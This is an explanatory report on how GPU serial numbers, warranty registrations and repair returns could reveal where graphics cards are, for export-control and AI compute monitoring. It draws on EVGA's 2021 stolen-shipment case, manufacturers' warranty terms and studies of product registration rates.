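# Warranty registrations, serial numbers and repair returns as evidence of where GPUs are

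## What serial numbers, warranty registrations and repair files record

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip designed for drawing images, and chips of the same kind now do most of the computing behind artificial intelligence. Consumers usually buy one as part of a graphics card, a board with its own memory, power circuits and cooler that plugs into a desktop computer. The maker gives each card a serial number and uses it in warranty service to check that the card is genuine, that it is still under warranty, and that the unit sent in is the one the owner reported. In the process, the maker builds up after-sale records, which cover a product once it has left the warehouse and consist of shipment lists by serial number, warranty registrations, warranty look-ups and repair returns.

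Interest in using these records to find groups of GPUs comes from export controls and from research on AI governance. The United States restricts exports of powerful chips, including a few consumer cards, and its officials want to know when a restricted unit turns up in the wrong country. AI governance researchers have proposed that governments monitor large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. A developer could try to avoid notice by spreading a run over many sites, so that no single site had an unusual amount of hardware. Most proposals for finding such hardware would build a check into the chip or require owners to report what they have. Using after-sale records requires neither, because companies already keep them for other reasons.

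### One card, from die to repair centre

In an invented example, a card from GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer line, ends up with an owner in Poland. NVIDIA first sells the GPU die, the unmounted processor, to a board partner, a company such as ASUS, MSI, Gigabyte or Zotac that buys GPU chips and sells finished cards under its own name. The paperwork for that sale must include a part number, a quantity and a delivery address, and NVIDIA may also log the individual dies in each delivery. Either way, the recorded location is the partner's factory or warehouse, which doesn't indicate where the card will be used.

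The partner mounts the die and prints a serial number on a label, normally with a bar code. This number identifies the card in the partner's systems. When a pallet leaves for a regional distributor, the partner can record which serial numbers are on it. Units made or shipped together form a lot, and where the partner keeps such lists, it can trace a serial number to its lot, and from there to an order, a date and the distributor's warehouse, in this case one outside Warsaw. This is probably the most complete record in the chain, since it requires nothing from the eventual owner, but it is also the least specific about place.

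After a card leaves the warehouse, how well it can be traced depends on the records each firm keeps. A distributor's invoice to a shop needs only a product code and a quantity, but some distributors also scan every serial number so that they can check whether they sold a faulty card that a shop returns. The shop's receipt shows the model and date, and an online shop also has a delivery address. If the shop scans the serial number at the till, its files link the card to a customer, but the board partner does not normally see those files.

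The partner hears directly from the owner only if the owner gets in touch. To register a warranty, the owner enters the card's serial number and contact details on the maker's site. A warranty look-up requires only the serial number, which someone might enter to see how long the cover lasts, perhaps before buying the card second-hand. The look-up records the number, the time and whatever network address the web server logged, which at best indicates where the person was.

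A warranty claim for a faulty card creates a much fuller record. Under the warranty for AMD's Radeon RX 6000 series, the claimant must be ready to give a name, address and telephone numbers, proof of purchase, a description of the product, its serial number and an explanation of the problem. The owner posts the card only after AMD issues an RMA number (return merchandise authorisation, the maker's permission and case number for sending a faulty unit back). A completed claim therefore links a serial number to a named person, a postal address and a purchase date, and the repair centre can compare the number on the form with the one on the card's label.

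### Who holds which file

No single company has all of these records. According to NVIDIA's *Product Warranties*, the partner warrants any GeForce card bought through a partner, and NVIDIA covers Founders Edition cards, which it sells under its own brand. AMD's warranty for the RX 6000 series likewise excludes boards that other companies make or brand. So the company that designed the chip may have no record of who owns a card built around it. Someone trying to trace fifty GeForce serial numbers would have to sort them by brand and ask each partner separately, then ask the distributors if the partners' records only showed which distributor received each card.

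NVIDIA also asks owners of most of its products to go to their distributor or reseller first. Owners who bought directly from NVIDIA, or whose distributor cannot help, use NVIDIA's own claims procedure. If a shop replaces a faulty card itself and sends the broken one back through its supplier, the maker may receive the serial number and a distributor's address but no information about the owner.

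A company that buys GPUs in a server from Dell or Lenovo will usually report a fault to that manufacturer, whose service file is likely to be organized by the server's serial number, with the GPUs listed as components.

### Serial numbers, part numbers and device identifiers

A GPU has several identifiers, some of which are unique to a single unit while others specify only the model. The table follows the definitions in the manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line program that comes with NVIDIA's drivers and displays information about the GPUs in a machine.

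| Identifier | What it picks out | Where a person can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | One board, which may hold more than one GPU | Printed label; software, if the board stores the number |
| Board part number | A model of board | Software |
| GPU part number | A type of GPU | Software |
| GPU UUID (universally unique identifier) | One GPU | Software only; it matches no label |
| Per-device identifier, a 64-bit number | One GPU | Software |
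| Chassis serial number | The server or rack enclosure around the GPU | Software, on recent server systems |

The per-device identifier is the closest thing in that manual to a die identifier, but NVIDIA defines it as belonging to the GPU and does not explain how it assigns the value. The board serial number matters most for warranty claims because claimants copy it from the label.

A workstation card displays most of these together. In *NVLink Not Active on Quadro RTX A5000 Pair Despite Physical Connection*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user posted the output for an RTX A5000 in August 2024, including a 13-digit serial number, a UUID, a board part number beginning 900 and a GPU part number, 2231-850-A1. Every RTX A5000 of the same version would share the two part numbers, so they help a repair centre spot a mislabelled card but can't distinguish one owner's card from another's.

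Software can read less from consumer cards. According to NVIDIA's manual, "very limited information" is available for GeForce cards outside the Titan series, and the program prints N/A where a product does not support a field. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, states that software can read the serial number on all products with an InfoROM, a small permanent store of configuration data on the board, and that the number matches the tag attached to the board. The entry does not list models, so it is unclear which GeForce cards this includes.

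Owners have tried to read serial numbers through software, with mixed results. In *Obtaining Nvidia GPU S/N via linux cli*, a thread on the forum of the password-cracking program hashcat, jodler303 (2016) asked how to get the serial numbers of several GeForce models. Another user ran nvidia-smi on a machine with eight GTX 980 cards and got N/A for all eight. jodler303 then tried a machine with two GTX 980s, which again gave N/A, and three GTX 1080s, a newer model, which each returned a number. The GTX 1080 results contradict a claim in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, that GeForce boards always show N/A. The contributor who made that claim also pointed out that several companies build GeForce cards, so a serial number alone is an unreliable way to identify a card unless NVIDIA coordinates their numbering. The hashcat thread does not record who built the GTX 1080s or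 whether the numbers matched the labels, so it cannot show that a partner's warranty desk would have recognised the numbers.

Evidence on newer cards is thinner still. In *Unable to Locate Serial Number for ASUS RTX 4090 GPU*, a thread on the Tom's Hardware forum, an owner reported finding no serial number in two common diagnostic programs, GPU-Z and AIDA64, and no label on the card even after taking it apart. This is one person's experience, and neither program is NVIDIA's own tool, but it shows that an owner can have a card and be unable to supply the number that a warranty claim needs.

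According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information*, AMD's Linux driver reports a serial number only for certain server cards. It reports a separate unique ID for newer GPUs, including consumer models, and that ID stays the same when the card moves to another machine.

For many consumer cards, software can read a UUID or something like it, while the warranty file records the serial number on the label. Matching the two requires a list made when both were visible, for instance when the partner first powered up the card for testing or when a repair centre had it on the bench. Partners may well keep such lists. Without one, a UUID taken from a running machine can't be matched to the after-sale records, and a serial number from a warranty file can't be checked against a machine without opening the case. The nvidia-smi tool shows the identifier to whoever is using the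 computer but doesn't send it to the maker.

Data-centre hardware is easier to identify from a distance. NVIDIA (2023) describes three ways to find a GPU's serial number: reading the label, using the driver tools, and querying the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators inspect a server remotely. The identifiers can still be incomplete. In NVIDIA's sample output for a server baseboard, the board and product entries hold the same serial number and the chassis entry is blank. NVIDIA also warns that some management controllers cannot list a GPU's serial number at all. On its newest server systems, however, the driver can read the serial number of the chassis and the GPU's slot within it, so one readout can tie a GPU to the rack around it, which is not possible for a gaming card in a desktop tower.

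### Three kinds of place

None of these identifiers contains a location. When an after-sale record gives a place, it comes from the paperwork accompanying the number and is one of the following.

- The first destination is where the maker shipped the unit, usually a distributor's warehouse. It exists for nearly every card if the maker keeps shipment lists. It is old by the time anyone looks at it, and it supports a conclusion about a country or a sales region and little more.
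- The owner's stated address is what somebody typed into a registration form. It can be exact to the door, but a maker has little reason to check it, and owners do not usually write in when they move house.
- The place of posting is where a faulty card began its journey to the repair centre. It is harder to invent, because the sender generally wants a working card back. It may still be a shop, an office or a forwarding agent.

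Suppose the owner of the invented card registered it from her parents' flat in Kraków, took the computer to Berlin for a job, and posted the card from her office in Potsdam when it failed. The partner now has Warsaw, Kraków and Potsdam on file. All three entries are accurate, but none shows that the card was used in Berlin. The most recent entry, Potsdam, also dates from when the card was boxed for shipping and not running.

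Repairs can make the record even less reliable. AMD reserves the right to replace a faulty card with a new or refurbished one, and the customer gives up title to the old card. The first destination on file for a refurbished card may therefore come from someone else's purchase, possibly in another country. The usefulness of the maker's records then depends on whether it logged the replacement's serial number against the claim.

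The recorded places are evidence of where a card has been, and sometimes of who had it. A card in a warehouse in the wrong country is suspicious whether or not it ever ran there, and so are several repair claims for different serial numbers from one address.

### Coverage and the missing cards

The first limit on what a set of records can show is its coverage, the share of all cards in use that it includes. A shipment list may include every card a partner made, but a repair file includes only cards that failed under warranty and whose owners thought a claim was worth the trouble.

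The value of a registration file as evidence depends as much on which cards are missing as on how many. If a random 5% of cards were registered, a warehouse with 1,000 cards would leave about fifty entries, enough to notice. But a warehouse operator is likely to decide once whether to register the whole stock, so the likelier outcomes are a thousand entries or none, and an operator with something to hide will choose none. Cards can also be missing because their owners have no warranty to claim. AMD's warranty on the RX 6000 series lasts two years and covers only the original buyer, for as long as that buyer owns the card, so second-hand buyers and owners in the third year have little reason to contact AMD. Old cards bought in bulk from previous owners would therefore be nearly absent from warranty records, and a buyer who wanted many GPUs cheaply and without questions would choose such cards.

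## How EVGA recognised stolen cards by their serial numbers

On 29 October 2021, thieves stole a shipment of graphics cards from a truck travelling from San Francisco to a distribution centre in southern California. The cards belonged to EVGA, a Californian board partner, and came from NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 30 series, the newest consumer line at the time. Four days later Jacob Freeman, a product manager, announced the theft on the company's forum in a thread titled *Notice of Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30-Series Graphics Cards* (EVGA_JacobF, 2021). He wrote that EVGA would neither register the stolen cards nor honour warranty claims on them. He added that a card that registered normally had not been on the truck, and that owners could also check a card by entering its serial number on EVGA's warranty-check page.

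Freeman gave the range of retail prices, from $329.99 to $1,959.99, but not the number of cards. Roth (2021) reported in *Someone stole an entire shipment of EVGA RTX graphics cards* that Freeman had no more details to offer because the police were still investigating. Two guesses from members of the forum thread, one of about 1,600 cards and the other of 2,400, rest on assumptions about how many pallets fit in a trailer and how many boxes fit on a pallet.

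### From a shipment list to a match

To recognise a stolen card, EVGA needed to know which serial numbers had been on the truck. A shipment list contains them if staff scan each box as the lot leaves the factory or warehouse. Staff don't have to open the boxes because, as forum regular Flint 1760 (2021) pointed out, EVGA's serial numbers were on the outside of the box as well as on the card.

After a theft, EVGA marks the serial numbers from the missing shipment in its warranty database. When somebody later enters a serial number to register a card or check its status, the software compares it with the marked numbers. A match means that this person probably has a card from the shipment, or has at least seen its label. Tom's Hardware's *EVGA's Stolen GPU Haul Turns Up in Vietnam* reported that EVGA had the serial and part numbers of the missing cards. How EVGA compiled them is not public,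 but the most likely source is packing data for the shipment.

EVGA could also spot a card it had never sold by its missing shipping date. The warranty for second-hand owners ran from the date one of EVGA's own stores first shipped the card. An EVGA employee posting as EVGA_Lee explained that a card stolen before then had no shipping date, so its warranty never started.

A missing warranty record is weaker evidence of theft than a serial number on a list of stolen cards, because the warranty check can also fail for legitimately bought cards. One forum member, mdb983, had bought a card directly from EVGA through Step-Up, the company's trade-in scheme. His account showed the card with five years of cover, but the warranty-check page could not determine its warranty. EVGA_Lee attributed this to a bug affecting Step-Up cards and had it corrected.

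### A query page instead of a published list

Several forum members wanted EVGA to publish the stolen serial numbers. toyboarder (2021) suggested that buyers could paste them into a spreadsheet and search it before paying. EVGA_Lee refused, arguing that a seller with stolen goods could remove the label. A buyer who had the serial number could use the check page, which required no login or personal details, so a list would not help them. It would also reveal how many cards were missing and which models they were, information EVGA was sharing only with the authorities.

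The lookup page has an advantage over a published list for tracing stolen cards, because each query can leave a record in EVGA's server logs, whereas people can search a list in private. It isn't known whether anyone at EVGA looked at those logs.

According to EVGA_Lee, the page would also tell anyone who entered a stolen number that the card was stolen and had no warranty, and would link to the forum thread. Another member, skyline090, suggested letting the person register the card so that the police could then visit. That would have given EVGA a name and contact details, but an innocent buyer would have been left believing that the card had a warranty. EVGA's choice was fairer to customers, but a dishonest holder who saw the warning could close the browser and sell the card elsewhere.

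### The cards in Ho Chi Minh City

A match became public in January 2022. Digital Trends' *Stolen EVGA graphics cards have been sold by Vietnamese retailer* reports that a man in Vietnam bought an RTX 3080 Ti from Nguyễn Công, a well-known computer retailer there. When he entered the serial number on EVGA's site, he got a message that the card came from the shipment stolen on 29 October. Tom's Hardware placed the purchase at the chain's Ho Chi Minh City branch. PC Gamer's *GPUs stolen in California truck heist turn up in Vietnam retailer* reports that the buyer had two RTX 3080 Ti cards and had the same problem with both.

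Reports differ on what he was doing when he saw the message. Digital Trends wrote that he was registering the card, while Carnevale, in *Stolen EVGA RTX 30-series GPUs go around the world*, described a warranty status check. The message favours Carnevale's version, because it referred to a serial number that the user was "attempting to check warranty status on". If he was only checking, he did not need to give EVGA his name or address. EVGA's server would have received a serial number that it could link to the truck, and perhaps a network address pointing to Vietnam.

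EVGA's database may have contributed only the proof that the card was stolen. The buyer, the shop, the supplier and the country became known through public posts. The buyer described his experience on Facebook, a group called Vietnam Gaming Drama shared the story, and technology sites picked it up. *Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30 Graphics Cards Found*, Progressive Robot's repost of an article from the hardware site Wccftech, includes a machine translation of the shop's public apology. The shop said that it had bought the cards as new and sealed from a company called Hoang Minh, and that it had not checked the serial numbers because it meant to resell the stock quickly. It learned about the theft when a customer posted the result of his own check.

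The same article described pictures of about thirty EVGA cards in the shop's stock, which would be between 1% and 2% of the shipment if the forum's guesses were right. Nobody reported checking all thirty serial numbers. Digital Trends wrote that it was still unclear who had stolen the cards or how they had reached Vietnam. An unnamed source in the Wccftech article thought they might have come through China but offered no evidence.

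The article also gave Hoang Minh's founding date as 24 November 2021, less than four weeks after the theft. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish that the firm knew where the cards came from, and other sellers may have handled them first. The only connection EVGA could make with certainty was between a truck in California and a customer in Vietnam more than two months later. Only the traders in between could trace the rest of the route, from their own invoices.

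After the discovery, the shop promised to contact its customers, take the cards back, refund the price and cover their costs. Hoang Minh, the wholesaler that had supplied the cards, had asked for them back, so the shop planned to return them there and not to EVGA. Notebookcheck's *A stolen truckload of EVGA GeForce RTX 30 GPUs turns up* likewise reported that the wholesaler had recalled the shipment. Carnevale thought EVGA was unlikely to reclaim much of the batch. Within weeks, the shop's address might no longer have shown where the cards were.

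One later sighting is much weaker evidence. In November 2022 a member of the forum thread in Russia claimed to have spotted a stolen card on Avito, an online marketplace, for about $985, but he gave no serial number and didn't explain how he had identified it.

### Tracing a lot without a theft

A board partner can use shipment lists in the same way for cards that were not stolen. Suppose it ships 1,000 cards to a distributor in Portugal and records their serial numbers. Some months later, registrations for many of those cards arrive from Brazil. The partner can look up the serial numbers, see that the cards went to the Portuguese distributor, and ask that distributor who bought them. The registrations would be evidence of diversion, the movement of a product to a buyer or country other than the one declared at sale.

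The evidence is less clear-cut than with stolen cards. No card from EVGA's truck had any legitimate reason to be in a shop, so one match was enough. Cards sold in Portugal can reach Brazil honestly, in the luggage of someone who moves house or through a second-hand sale. The partner therefore needs to know how many foreign registrations a normal lot produces. If owners register 5% of the 1,000 cards, the partner has fifty registrations to work with. If 2% of registrations usually come from outside the sales region, it should expect one. Five or more would turn up by chance in only about 3 lots in 1,000, provided that owners move their cards independently of one another. (All these rates are invented for the example.)

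That condition often fails because one online shop that sells abroad can move dozens of cards at once without breaking any rule. Even if the condition held, a partner that checked 1,000 lots would expect about three false alarms. An unusual lot is a reason to question a distributor, who may know only the next buyer. If that buyer resold the cards, someone has to check another set of invoices, which may not list serial numbers.

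EVGA seems to have been able to look up who had received a given card, as this method requires. When forum members worried that stolen cards would end up in ordinary shops, EVGA_Lee replied that established resellers knew they had to buy from EVGA or its authorised distributors, and that a card had no warranty if EVGA had no record of shipping it to the reseller or a distributor. However, this was a rule for refusing warranty claims, not a documented case of a partner tracing a diverted lot back to a distributor.

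### Who types in the number

In Vietnam, the match depended on a customer deciding to check his card. The shop offered a one-month warranty, while Notebookcheck reported that EVGA's own lasted one to three years. According to KitGuru, one month was quite common for cards imported to Vietnam through less official channels, and buyers accepted it because the price was low, the equivalent of £1,294 for a boxed RTX 3080 Ti. A customer who has knowingly given up the maker's warranty has less reason to visit the maker's site, though the short warranty may also have made a few buyers curious about what EVGA would cover.

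EVGA's customers had more reason than most to look up a serial number, because its standard warranty could pass to a second-hand owner with proof of purchase, and its check page showed what cover that owner would get. An equally accurate list of stolen serial numbers would probably produce fewer matches at a company such as AMD, whose RX 6000 warranty does not pass to second-hand buyers.

Finding a match could also leave the owner worse off. EVGA had warned that buying or receiving stolen property was an offence, and EVGA_Lee wrote that an unaware buyer generally had a legal defence if he surrendered the card on learning it was stolen. Surrendering it meant losing a scarce and expensive product and then trying to recover the money from the seller. Unlike the Vietnamese buyer, who could complain to a large shop with a reputation to protect, someone who had paid cash to a stranger might prefer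 to keep quiet about a card that worked well.

Sellers can also weaken the method by removing the label or refusing to give the number before payment. A forum member feared that a dishonest shop worker could swap stolen cards for clean ones, so that an ordinary customer would receive a flagged card. EVGA's page would then correctly match the card, but the person holding it would have bought it from a legitimate shop.

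A serial number check can find a stolen card only if someone enters the number. Several forum members suspected that the thieves would use the cards to mine cryptocurrency, which means running them around the clock to earn digital coins. One expected them to appear on eBay as used cards in 2024 or 2025. This was speculation, but a stolen card can run in a warehouse for years without anyone checking its serial number, and its warranty may have expired by the time it reaches a second-hand buyer.

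A match that late is possible only if the list and the page that checks it still exist. EVGA later left the graphics card business. A copy of Freeman's notice stayed on its forum, with his account now marked "EVGA Alumni", but it is unclear what happened to the serial numbers. The police were due to receive the details of the stolen cards, so they may still have a copy to compare with the label on a seized card. But if EVGA no longer runs the look-up, it can't warn a buyer that a card is stolen or learn where the card has gone.

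## Region-limited warranties and registration at MSI, Gigabyte, Intel and others

EVGA's transferable warranty gave second-hand owners a reason to check a serial number, but some other makers' warranties don't cover them. NVIDIA's *Graphics Cards Warranty Information* excludes anyone who acquires a Founders Edition card used, and ZOTAC's US terms, last updated in March 2026, cover only the original buyer. Such terms largely determine whose cards appear in a maker's after-sale records, other than shipment lists.

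Published terms differ considerably in form. Gigabyte's *Warranty* deals with graphics cards in one paragraph, MSI's *How to check the status of my warranty* is a help page for all MSI products, and Intel has a two-sentence support article on its own-brand Arc cards. MSI's UK store adds a list of exclusions. ASRock (2023) tells American customers which kinds of damage void their warranty. ZOTAC has separate terms for Europe, and ASUS's text for Australia and New Zealand dates from May 2021. Where the table has "not stated", the maker may still have a rule in another document.

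| Maker and market | Length | Region limit | What registration earns | What ends cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | Varies by region | Region of purchase | Faster service | Missing serial label (UK store) |
| Gigabyte | 3 years | "Local" cover | Longer cover on some models, for at most two cards of a model per account | Mining, or other use outside a desktop PC |
| ZOTAC, Europe | 3 years (RTX 30 series and newer) | Varies by region | 2 more years | Mining; altered or missing serial number; report of theft |
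| ZOTAC, US | 3 years | Only new cards from authorised US resellers | Terms list no registration step | Mining; missing serial label; report of theft |
| Intel Arc | Not stated | Country of purchase | Not stated | Not stated |
| ASRock, US | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Missing or distorted serial label |
| ASUS, Australia and New Zealand | Varies by region | Not stated | Not stated | Missing serial label; disassembly; no cover for damage from mining |
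| NVIDIA Founders Edition | 3 years | Not stated | Not stated | Data-centre use or commercial GPU clusters |

### Claims from outside the region

MSI offers no warranty or repair outside the region of purchase, except for laptops and handheld computers, which get twelve months of international cover. Intel exchanges a faulty Arc card only if the owner makes the claim in the country of purchase. Gigabyte refers owners back to the place where they ordered the card.

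The first owner of a card does not always live in the country where it was bought. MSI's *Warranty Policy*, on its Malaysian store, addresses orders placed from another region through sites such as Amazon and Newegg. According to MSI's leaflet for graphics cards, those orders carry the warranty terms of the country where the online retailer processes the transaction. A card that a gamer in Chile orders from an American site therefore has American terms, and it may ship directly from a US warehouse to Santiago. MSI would need the receipt to tell this card from a diverted one.

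Suppose an owner in Brazil asks MSI's local office to repair a card that MSI shipped to Portugal. The office can look up the serial number, see that the card belongs to another region and refuse the claim. If it logs the refusal, MSI has a serial number, a name and a country that doesn't match the shipment list, and it knows the card was recently in Brazil. None of the makers in the table says in its terms whether it keeps records of refused claims, and no count of them seems to be public.

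The same rule keeps most such claims from reaching the maker. If ten cards from the Portuguese shipment break in Brazil and eight of the owners know about the region limit, MSI will hear about two at most. Those two are probably the less interesting ones, because a trader who moves cards by the hundred will know the rule and allow for it in the price, as the Vietnamese shops did when they sold imported cards with one month's cover. A student who brought a card over in a suitcase may not know it. Refused claims would therefore underrepresent traders relative to people who moved abroad.

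Region limits can also lead a manufacturer to record the wrong location for a card. Intel asks owners who are abroad to make warranty requests from the country of purchase. An owner can post the card to a relative there, who files the claim, and Intel's record will look as if the card had never left. ZOTAC's American branch disclaims customs duties on products that customers return from abroad, so it evidently expects some foreign claims. But it will not send repaired cards outside the United States, or to P.O. boxes or military addresses, so a foreign owner has to give it the American street address of a friend or a forwarding company.

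### Six months of cover in Russia

A shorter warranty gives owners less time in which they have a reason to contact the maker. During the graphics card shortage of 2021, MSI's Russian branch cut its warranty on some models from 36 months to six. Tom's Hardware's *MSI Russia Reduces Some Graphics Card Warranties* listed eighteen models. Six were Radeon cards with "Miner" in their names, and twelve were GeForce gaming cards, from the GTX 1660 to the RTX 3090. PC Gamer's *Cryptocurrency mining has started eroding graphics card warranties in some territories* put the number at nineteen.

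Both outlets suspected mining was the reason, since miners were buying gaming cards and running them day and night. But MSI told PC Gamer that the change applied only in Russia and only to specific models, and was "due to a change in national regulations over there". The article doesn't identify the regulation, so the explanation is hard to check. A new Russian rule would explain the limit to one country, but it's less clear why it would affect only these models, a third of which MSI had made for miners.

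Whatever the reason, the period in which MSI could expect to hear about these cards had shrunk by five-sixths. But all twelve GeForce models had "RU" at the end of their names, apparently because MSI made them for the Russian market. Anyone who finds one in another country can tell from the box that it has moved, without access to MSI's database.

The shortest warranties went to cards that people typically buy in bulk. PC Gamer found a Romanian retailer selling the Gigabyte CMP 30HX, a mining-only card without display outputs, with a 90-day warranty. A mining company that bought a few hundred of them would have had only three months in which a warranty claim could put it in Gigabyte's records.

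### Gigabyte's two-card limit

Gigabyte's graphics cards, except the Mining Series, have a three-year warranty that does not require registration. Owners of certain models can extend it by registering online, but one account may register no more than two cards of the same model for the extension within a year of the purchase date. The cards are "intended only for use with desktop PCs", and any other use, such as cryptocurrency mining, voids the warranty. The Australian version of Gigabyte's *Warranty* has identical wording, so the limit applies in more than one market.

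Gigabyte offers the warranty extension only on some models, so owners of other models get nothing for registering. Whole product lines may therefore be nearly absent from its registration records.

A company that buys 500 identical cards can register only two of them with one account, so registering them all would take 250 accounts. If the cards run in racks instead of desktop PCs, the warranty extension would be void anyway. The company therefore has almost no reason to register, and if it does register two cards, its record will look the same as that of a household with two gaming PCs. Gigabyte could see the size of a large holding only if the buyer opened many accounts and someone there connected them, for example through a shared address or consecutive serial numbers.

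Gigabyte does not give a reason for the limit, but it presumably wants to keep miners and resellers from claiming a benefit meant for gamers. The wording does not make clear whether an account could register a third card after the year ends, but that would make little difference to an owner of 500 cards.

NVIDIA limits its Founders Edition warranty by how the card is used. The warranty covers only consumers, and using a card in a data centre or in "GPU cluster commercial deployments" voids it. No other text in the table mentions clusters. An AI developer who installed Founders Edition cards in a server room would have no cover, and could make a claim only by hiding how the cards were used.

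ASUS's warranty excludes damage from mining, and ZOTAC's ends if a card is used for mining, unless ZOTAC designed it for that purpose. Neither company's terms mention AI work, but both exclude misuse, and ZOTAC's European terms also exclude overloading. A maker could therefore try to refuse a claim on a card that had run around the clock in a rack, though it is unclear how often any would.

ZOTAC's European terms are also the clearest case in which a bulk buyer would gain by registering. Buyers who register online within thirty days of purchase get two extra years of warranty on cards from the RTX 30 series or later, and three years on top of two for older series. The published terms set no limit on the number of cards per person. A company that registered 500 new RTX 30 or later cards would gain 1,000 card-years of cover, and ZOTAC would have 500 entries with the same name and similar dates.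 However, registration requires consent to ZOTAC collecting the company's data, and a company that wanted to avoid notice could forgo the extension. Used cards don't qualify because only the original purchaser can claim the extension.

A company that buys in bulk directly from ZOTAC, such as a distributor, appears in the sales ledger instead. Under its commercial terms, ZOTAC owns the goods until the customer has paid and met its other obligations. Until then, ZOTAC may enter the customer's premises during business hours to inspect the goods or take them back, which is an unusually direct way to find out where cards are. But the customer may resell the cards in the meantime, and its buyers cannot claim under this commercial warranty.

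### Missing labels and missing receipts

ASRock requires a serial label with a clearly visible number and barcode, and returns a card unrepaired if the owner has removed or distorted the label. Removing it, perhaps to hide where the card came from, therefore takes the card out of the warranty records permanently. Breaking the seals that makers sometimes place over screws matters less, since neither ASRock nor ZOTAC treats a broken seal as the end of the warranty in the United States.

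When an owner has no proof of purchase, MSI starts the warranty from the manufacturing date, which it works out from the serial number. ZOTAC in Europe uses the production date in its own records. Both companies can therefore date a card without the owner's help. ZOTAC's American branch also checks that a returned card matches the serial number and configuration it had when it left the factory, which probably requires a record of how each card was built. But without a receipt, the maker has no evidence of where the owner bought the card.

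### How many owners register

The makers do not publish what share of their graphics cards owners register, and no public study appears to have measured it. The nearest evidence is on household appliances and baby products, where safety regulators study registration because recalls work better when the maker can write to the owners.

The best measurements of registration rates are in *Trials to increase rates of consumer product registration* (2023), published by the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). The trials counted registrations against the number of machines produced instead of relying on people's memories. In the first trial, Whirlpool gave each of 16,233 tumble dryers a code that owners entered when registering online. Production batches of about 96 dryers rotated through four groups. The control group came with the usual registration card and sticker. The other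 groups also had a message from the regulator, either on those materials, in a separate leaflet, or both. Whirlpool made the dryers throughout 2021, and the trial counted registrations until June 2022. Owners registered 21% of the control group online, 25% of the dryers with the message on the usual materials and 23% of those with the leaflet. Dryers with both did no better than the control group.

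A trial with Beko covered 59,081 fridges and washing machines. Owners registered online 5.5% of the machines in the control group (1,900 of 34,548) and 11% of those with both the message and the leaflet. The two groups contained different models and differed in size, so some of the difference in registration may come from the products.

Neither figure includes telephone registrations. D&G, the company that handles registration for both manufacturers, put these at about 60% of the total. If that share held for the dryers, 21% registered online would mean about 52% registered overall, close to the 53% of people in an earlier survey who said they had registered a recent large appliance. The same calculation gives about 14% for Beko. Registration rates can evidently differ widely between two makers of ordinary kitchen appliances in the same country.

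American figures for baby products are in a similar range. For its *Staff Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(d)* (2016), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked 37 firms about recalls of products such as strollers and cribs, which by law must come with a postage-paid registration card. Sixteen answered. In the eighteen recalls where some or all of the products came with cards, buyers had registered 13% on average, ranging from 1% to 45%. The staff did not design the questions to support estimates for the whole industry, and firms with poor records may have been less likely to reply.

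In twelve of those recalls, every product had come with a registration card, and buyers had returned 12% of the cards on average. The firms still tried to contact 34% of buyers directly, because they also had sales and customer service databases. An online shop's order history may likewise cover more graphics card owners than the maker's registration file, although not every shop records serial numbers. The British trial report found that appliance retailers typically do not know a product's serial number at the point of sale.

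People report higher registration rates in surveys. OPSS (2023) surveyed 10,182 UK adults in late 2022 and found that 32% of those who bought a product they could register said they had done so. For large appliances, the figure was 66%. According to industry figures from about four years earlier in The Retail Bulletin's *New research launched on registering household appliances*, less than a third of large appliances were registered. Of the people who registered in the OPSS survey, 43% used a manufacturer's website and 26% a retailer's, so only about 14% of buyers of registrable products had registered on a manufacturer's site.

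Graphics cards may well be registered less often than appliances, because most makers offer little in return. In the same survey, 74% of those who registered did so to validate a warranty, and 39% of those who did not register did not know they could. OPSS's *Your voice matters* (2026), which covers eight survey waves from 2020 to 2024, found that registration had risen but that warranties were still the main reason for it. MSI only recommends registration, to make later service requests easier, and ASUS asks for a sales receipt in its Australian terms, which do not mention registration.

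Registration rates also depend on who owns the card. Schoettle and Sivak (2015) surveyed 522 American adults for *Consumer Preferences Regarding Product Registration*. About 45% said they were very likely to register an electronic device, against 56% for a major appliance. Among people aged 18 to 29, 24% said they never registered anything they bought, compared with 11% of those aged 60 or over. These habits are self-reported, but gaming card buyers are probably younger than appliance buyers, which would lower their registration rate. However, 78% of respondents said they were more likely to register something expensive, which would raise the rate for the most expensive cards. A rate between 5% and 20% seems plausible for a typical maker, and a higher one where registering adds two years of cover.

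Makers can also change the registration rate by changing their warranty terms. In 2022, ZOTAC's American warranty lasted two years, with a third for owners who registered within thirty days. In *Announcing automatic product registration and warranty extension on graphics cards*, ZOTAC said its own store would register new cards for the buyer, starting with purchases on 1 July 2022. Refurbished and open-box cards did not qualify. The March 2026 terms give all original buyers three years with a receipt. An American who buys a ZOTAC card elsewhere no longer has to register to get the third year, so the company has probably lost many of the names that the offer used to bring in.

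## What vendors learn when a card is sent back for repair

Few owners gain much by registering a working card, but an owner whose card has failed has a good reason to contact the maker. A direct claim gives the maker the owner's details and the card itself, so staff can read its label.

### From the first ticket to the replacement

EVGA's *RMA Process* describes a typical claim. The owner creates an account, registers the card, and contacts customer service. Staff try to solve the problem and open a support ticket, and the owner then submits the original invoice or receipt. EVGA reviews the request within one business day and, if it approves, emails an RMA number and a shipping address. The owner pays to ship the card, and EVGA sends a replacement within three business days of receiving the returned card undamaged.

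An original owner can also ask EVGA to send the replacement first by paying the card's price as a deposit through PayPal. The faulty card must reach EVGA within 14 days after the replacement ships. EVGA therefore has a delivery address and a payment before it sees the old card.

EVGA tests a returned card before replacing it only if the card is a recertified unit, with a part number ending in -RX. It may replace other cards before confirming the fault, so some of the cards recorded as "defective" in its files probably worked.

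Intel asks for more information than EVGA. Intel's *What Information Do I Need to Provide When Requesting a Warranty Return?* applies to 1,525 products, from cooling fans to server boards. The claimant gives a name or business name, an email address, a telephone number, a shipping address, the serial and part numbers and a description of the problem. Some countries also require a national identity number to clear the parcel through customs. The receipt must show the claimant as the original purchaser, and Intel checks whether it is authentic. A claimant who gives a false name therefore needs a receipt in that name.

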